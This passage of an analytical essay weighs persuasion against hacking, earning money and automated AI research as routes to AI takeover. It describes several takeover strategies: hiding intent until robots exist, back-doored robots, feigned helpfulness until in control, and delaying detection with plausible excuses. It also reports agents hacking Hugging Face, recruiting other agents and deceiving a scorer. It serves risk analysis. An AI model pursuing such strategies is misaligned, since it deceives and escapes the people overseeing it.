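| When will it happen? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years; median estimate of 50 years; a 10 to 20 percent chance of never |
| What mainly limits humanoid robots? | Their ability to think and learn | Also their hands, cost, reliability and need for repair |
| Could AI replace experts' unwritten knowledge? | Yes, through training or trial and error | Perhaps, but it could take decades |
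| Who will do the awkward last 1 percent of the work? | General-purpose robots | Probably people, for a long time |

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier, he saw Starship's small delivery robots at a university and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't. Humanoid robots are much harder to build, and one that needs a new elbow motor every week would be too expensive for most jobs. Lee expects that producing hundreds of millions of affordable, durable humanoid robots will take 10 to 20 years after someone builds one with all the necessary human abilities.

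Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year after ten years. Manufacturers could therefore meet her forecast, but only if the robots can do the work and last long enough to be worth making, which Lee doubts.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in the industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these workers' tasks beforehand because automating them would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experimenting, and might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even very intelligent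 AI could invent radically new technology so quickly.

Lee's examples are a good reason to expect delays, but they come from robots that still needed a lot of human engineering. They are weaker evidence about the world Cotra forecasts, in which AI does most of the engineering. For now, people remain essential. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that output in every major part of the economy would fall to zero if all humans stopped working.

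How many people a persuasive AI needs may matter more than when it stops needing any. Lee thinks an AI could run a society by giving orders to people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, if those people were willing to obey. He hopes they would refuse, and estimates that the AI would need tens of millions of them because awkward jobs are scattered around the world. Cotra thinks a few thousand "coerced people or willing defectors" could eventually be enough to keep the AI running.

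Persuasion could then matter much more. At the earlier guess of one devoted user in 10,000, a popular assistant would have 70,000 followers. That is far too few to replace tens of millions of workers, but more than enough if the AI needs only a few thousand people and can find followers with the right skills in the right places.

### Power that people could still take back

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with its power if it were extraordinarily persuasive but couldn't solve robotics or run civilization without humans. They also ask how this would differ from a chief executive who convinces people to live by a chosen set of values. Another commenter replies that once the AI had convinced everyone that AI was safe, it would speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilization, and then take over.

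An AI may need little persuasion to get robots built, since robots that can do most jobs would be very profitable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AIs could design robots and manage the human workers who build them, until robots and factories could produce more of themselves. A persuasive AI would mainly have to persuade people not to insist on safeguards that would slow this down.

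However, the AI in this question can't solve robotics, so human engineers or other AIs would have to do it. If other AIs did it, they might end up controlling the robots, and they would have no particular reason to obey the persuasive AI. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get people to build robots with hidden back doors, but creating a back door that inspectors miss takes technical skill, as the XZ Utils affair showed. Without a back door, the persuasive AI would need people to put it in charge of the robots openly and leave it there.

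The AI would also have to keep its intentions secret until the robots were ready. If the chance of exposure were 10 percent a year, the AI would have a 35 percent chance of staying undetected for ten years, which is roughly the wait Cotra forecasts, and about a 0.5 percent chance over the 50 years of Lee's median estimate.

Until then, whether the AI has decisive power depends on what would happen if everyone learned the truth. If engineers could switch off its servers and soldiers would refuse its orders, it does not have decisive power, however great its influence. It would have at most a major strategic advantage, and only if it could start a catastrophic war before they acted.

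Cotra thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Dictators do this on a smaller scale, relying on farmers and electricians who would gladly be rid of them. But those workers obey because of police, wages and the difficulty of organizing a revolt, so an AI with similar control would no longer be ruling by persuasion alone.

An AI's dependence on people can also shrink gradually, as Clark's *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues about AI-run industry in space. The paper treats progress toward self-sufficient AI as a measure of how much bargaining power humans are losing. Each job that robots take over leaves fewer people whose refusal could stop the AI, so a society that waits for proof of bad intentions might act too late.

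## Whether other abilities would carry the later steps

An AI would depend far more on engineering than on persuasion once robots could run its power stations, but other abilities might replace persuasion much earlier. An AI that can break into a data center doesn't have to persuade anyone to rent it servers, and one that earns money doesn't have to ask for donations.

The main alternatives to social manipulation on Bostrom's list of superpowers are hacking, economic productivity and AI research. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI, is the main form of intelligence amplification.

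### What each ability provides

| Ability | What it provides directly | Human cooperation it needs | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Other people's decisions, such as a payment or a password | Someone has to agree every time | Anyone the AI approaches |
| Hacking | Data, computing power, control of connected machines | Little at first, though people still maintain the machines | The victim, perhaps only after some days |
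| Economic productivity | Income | Customers, and someone to hold the account | Customers and banks, who see an ordinary business |
| AI research | More capable AI | Chips and permission to run experiments | The developer, but few outsiders |

Persuasion and paid work both need other people's agreement, but a customer who gets good service has nothing to report. An AI also doesn't have to hide research it does for its developer, because the developer asked for it.

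### Hacking

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Persuasion seems to have played almost no part, based on what *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found in the agents' records. Some agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it, but the break-in did not depend on those requests.

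Some of the agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. The recruits were easy to win over, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model and many had the same goal. Even so, this kind of persuasion could matter in a takeover. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, guesses that AIs at different companies would have trouble coordinating, and an AI good at recruiting other AIs might overcome that.

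According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents that tried to hide their actions did so to fool an automated scoring system, not human investigators. An AI trying to hide from people might have stayed hidden for longer.

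A year earlier, in an interview recorded in July 2025 (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), Karnofsky considered cyberattacks an overrated danger. He pointed out that attacks on power and water systems have done little damage so far, because staff can usually restart the equipment by hand within hours. Defenders also have options they avoid because they are inconvenient, such as disconnecting systems or requiring more identity checks. These are good reasons to doubt that hacking alone could bring down a country, but they are less relevant to an AI that wants to steal computing power quietly.

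He thought the most credible harm from cyberattacks came from ordinary crime, such as emailing a company a fake invoice. Such fraud usually depends on an employee believing the email rather than on a software flaw. Hacking and persuasion therefore overlap, and the easiest way into a well-defended system may be through someone who works there.

### Earning money

AI systems already earn a lot of money, though not for themselves. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers.

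The companies own this money and decide how to spend it. They spend much of it on computing power, so AI that does useful work gets more chips to run on without asking for donations. A misaligned AI would benefit from this only as long as its developer kept using it, and it couldn't spend the money on secret projects without stealing it or persuading someone to hand it over.

The type of business an AI runs may matter as much as its earnings. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried more about an AI that ran a shipping company with self-driving trucks, ships and planes than about one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to act in the physical world. The company would also already own vehicles that the AI could direct.

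### Automated AI research

AI was already good at programming and mathematics in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions an OpenAI model that came second in the world finals of a programming contest. Since then, AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors.

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup,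 and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

The exact figure is uncertain. The team estimated a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, where improvement is easy to measure. It is less clear that AI is improving as quickly at running a secret organization or judging when a general is ready to act, since nobody can score thousands of attempts at those.

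The METR team found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration in the coming year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, less than a year away. That is a much bigger claim than a doubled pace, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

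None of this required an AI to persuade anyone, because Anthropic wanted the results and gave its models the work. Outsiders can see very little of that work. Anthropic let METR examine confidential data but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Even people who see the evidence can disagree about how far an AI has advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An AI that gained power through research would do so in view of its developer, but the developer might not recognize when it had become dangerous.

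### Karnofsky's two positions

Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could take over without being smarter or more persuasive than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, rather than subtle manipulation.

His argument relies on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

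Persuasion is one of several tools in this story. Besides recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, the AIs might find security flaws in their developer's servers and pretend to work for the company while using its computers for their own projects. They could still do this if they failed to recruit anyone.

Karnofsky repeated the argument in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that an extremely intelligent AI might be able to convince us of anything, or might not, and that people who doubt it can leave the idea out. He said a very large number of AIs as capable as the best humans would be dangerous enough.

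By July 2025 he was more openly skeptical about persuasion. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company, but his argument can be judged without trusting him. He argued that a science would progress much faster if it suddenly gained a million more scientists, but that a million more persuasion experts would achieve very little. Political campaigns already spend heavily on changing votes, and the effects are tiny. The best advice researchers have found is simple, such as emphasizing issues on which voters already agree with the candidate.

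He also discounted experiments that report large effects on opinions. In his view, many of them ask about subjects that people have never thought about and don't act on. He was skeptical about persuading strangers and "mind-hacking", but very worried about AI companions, which could form close relationships with people and then recruit them as allies.

Later evidence partly supports him. The petition experiments showed that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but mostly among people who already agreed. Karnofsky expected early warning to come from researchers such as Josh Kalla. Kalla later helped run the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, which barely changed anyone's views.

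But a political campaign has to persuade many voters while a rival campaign argues against it. An AI that needs one engineer can choose among thousands, and there may be nobody arguing the other side. Karnofsky's comparison is therefore a better argument that an AI would fail to win over a population than that it would fail to recruit a few well-placed people, and his worry about companions suggests he might agree.

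### Why he worries more about research

Karnofsky thinks research and development is the ability that put humans, who are not especially strong or fast, in charge of the planet. In a conflict with AIs, humans would start with most of the resources and would be defending their own territory. He thinks better technology is the main way AIs could overcome both advantages.

AI research especially worries him because it could produce every other ability. If AIs matched human AI researchers, he gives about even odds that the next six to 12 months would bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. He says even the mind-hacking he now doubts would then become a possibility. An AI might therefore become extraordinarily persuasive after becoming extraordinarily good at research, which reverses the order in the classic argument.

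Skeptics reply that a company with a million more researchers would have no more chips to run experiments on. Karnofsky doubts that this would make the extra researchers useless, since companies already pay enormous sums for a few of the best ones. He expects such a company to look for improvements that need little computing power. He accepts that discoveries get harder as a field matures, but thinks the increase in researchers would be large enough to outweigh this.

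He also said in 2025 that AI takeover was very hard to imagine as long as AIs could not do research as well as a good human team. METR's findings don't show that AIs can now replace such a team, but they make his view less reassuring than it was.

Other people who expect AI to bring overwhelming power tend to give similar reasons. Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' published statements into three schools of thought. Experts in one school expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else through automated AI research and new military technology, such as drone swarms and better missile defenses. Mass manipulation appears mainly in the arguments of a different school, whose members expect AI to replace many workers without letting anyone take over the world. Amadori and colleagues did not count how many experts hold each view.

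### The case for expecting persuasion first

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted the opposite order in October 2023. He wrote that AI would probably reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that the results could be very strange. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, in which Altman gives no reasons for his prediction.

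In typed arguments about policy, AI has beaten the best human persuaders that researchers could recruit. But the winning systems were general-purpose models that could also write software and do research, so persuasion did not arrive years ahead of other abilities.

In October 2025, Altman was more concerned about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. A popular chatbot that gradually changed what hundreds of millions of people believe could have enormous effects, but it wouldn't gain control of anything unless the new beliefs led people to hand over power.

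The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes the stronger claim that an AI only a little more persuasive than the most successful dictators could take power. A small advantage can decide a close contest. An AI that changes one vote in a hundred would decide an election between two tied candidates, but it would not change the result if one candidate led by 20 points. A slightly superior persuader would therefore need to find contests that were already nearly even, and choosing them well takes strategic skill.

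A small advantage in research could matter more than a small advantage in persuasion because research results accumulate. A discovery remains useful after the researcher has left and can make the next one easier. A persuaded person may change her mind, so an AI that relied on persuasion to build lasting power would have to keep persuading the same people.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

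In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect.

Bostrom compares a future AI's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

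One member of the reading group argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to people with today's technology, so the later gains came from accumulated knowledge. But another pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Intelligence seems to have made accumulating knowledge possible, but turning intelligence into power took thousands of years and a great many people.

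Davis's objection applies especially to persuasion. If nine out of ten people would already agree to a request, even a perfect persuader can win over only the tenth. More skill at persuasion also doesn't help if the person who agrees lacks the authority or equipment to help. Research has limits too, since experiments take time and chips, but nobody knows of a similar ceiling on how useful an invention can be.

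Karnofsky's argument from numbers avoids part of the objection because it assumes only that hundreds of millions of ordinarily capable AIs would be powerful, not that one brilliant AI would be. These AIs would still have to turn their work into weapons, factories or control of other people's machines.

### Is an AI that can only persuade realistic?

Nobody has built an AI that is extraordinarily persuasive but no better than ordinary at everything else, and current methods are unlikely to produce one by accident. Developers train leading models on a very wide range of material and have strong commercial reasons to make them good at programming and research. An AI able to plan a long campaign of manipulation would probably be good at some of those things too.

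Somebody could deliberately build an AI that specializes in persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small model much more persuasive by adding a reward model to choose its replies. An advertiser or a political party might want such a system because it would be cheap. But the method selects replies that change opinions within a few minutes and doesn't teach the model to plan over years, so the resulting system would be poorly suited to taking over the world by itself.

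An AI could also have many abilities but be able to use only one. A chatbot with no Internet access and no way to run programs can only talk, however good it is at hacking. Persuasion would then be its way out, as in the AI-box experiments. Once a user gave it an Internet connection or ran a program it had written, it could use its other abilities too. Even before that, its technical knowledge could make it more persuasive, because it could offer a user working code.

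Better computer security could make such cases more common. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers if defenders can find and fix every flaw first. An AI that faced nearly perfect software would have more reason to manipulate the people who used it. Persuasion might therefore become more important relative to hacking as AI improved, even if it couldn't replace research or industry.

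Some AIs might need neither. Karnofsky describes a strategy in which a misaligned AI stays helpful and honest and waits. People give it more and more work, let it write everyone's software, and build more capable versions because doing so is profitable. The AI acts only once it is in charge of almost everything. Until then, it would gain people's trust by doing its job well, and nobody would have much evidence against it because it had never misbehaved.

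### How persuasion could help other abilities

In a mixed route, an AI uses persuasion to get past an obstacle that it can't overcome by technical means, then relies on other abilities for the remaining steps. Claude tried persuasion in this way in the simulation when it turned to Jenny, the junior researcher, after the system blocked its email. The XZ Utils attackers instead used programming skill to earn a maintainer's trust.

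Persuasion could also delay a response. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. If an engineer notices something odd in an AI's records and the AI offers a convincing innocent explanation, she may wait before raising the alarm. How much the delay helps the AI depends on what it can do in that time. If automated research were producing three years of progress in one year, each month of delay would allow as much progress as three months did before. An AI that could only talk would gain little from the extra month beyond more time to persuade people.

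An AI relying on other abilities might also need people for physical work. One that had designed a new machine might need a few people to assemble it, and one that had stolen computing power might need a technician to keep the servers running. It could pay for much of this help, but persuasion might cost less or work on people who would refuse the money.

The table uses made-up probabilities to show how persuasion could make a large difference in such a plan without being enough on its own. The AI must escape its developer's control, invent something that gives it an overwhelming advantage, and get people to build it.

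| The AI's abilities | Escapes | Invents | Gets it built | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill only | 20 percent | 60 percent | 20 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Persuasion only | 60 percent | 1 percent | 60 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Both | 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 21.6 percent |

Adding persuasion to technical skill makes success nine times as likely. But the AI that can only persuade (second row) has less than a one in 250 chance, because it almost always fails at the invention. A reader who looked at only one of these figures might wrongly conclude that persuasion was the decisive ability or that it didn't matter.

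The increase also depends on what else the AI could use. If hacking gave it the same 60 percent chance of escaping as persuasion would, and paying workers gave it the same chance of getting the invention built, persuasion would add nothing. Persuasion would be most valuable where those substitutes fail. For example, offering a bribe to an official deciding whether to shut the AI down would confirm that something was wrong, while a reassuring explanation might not.
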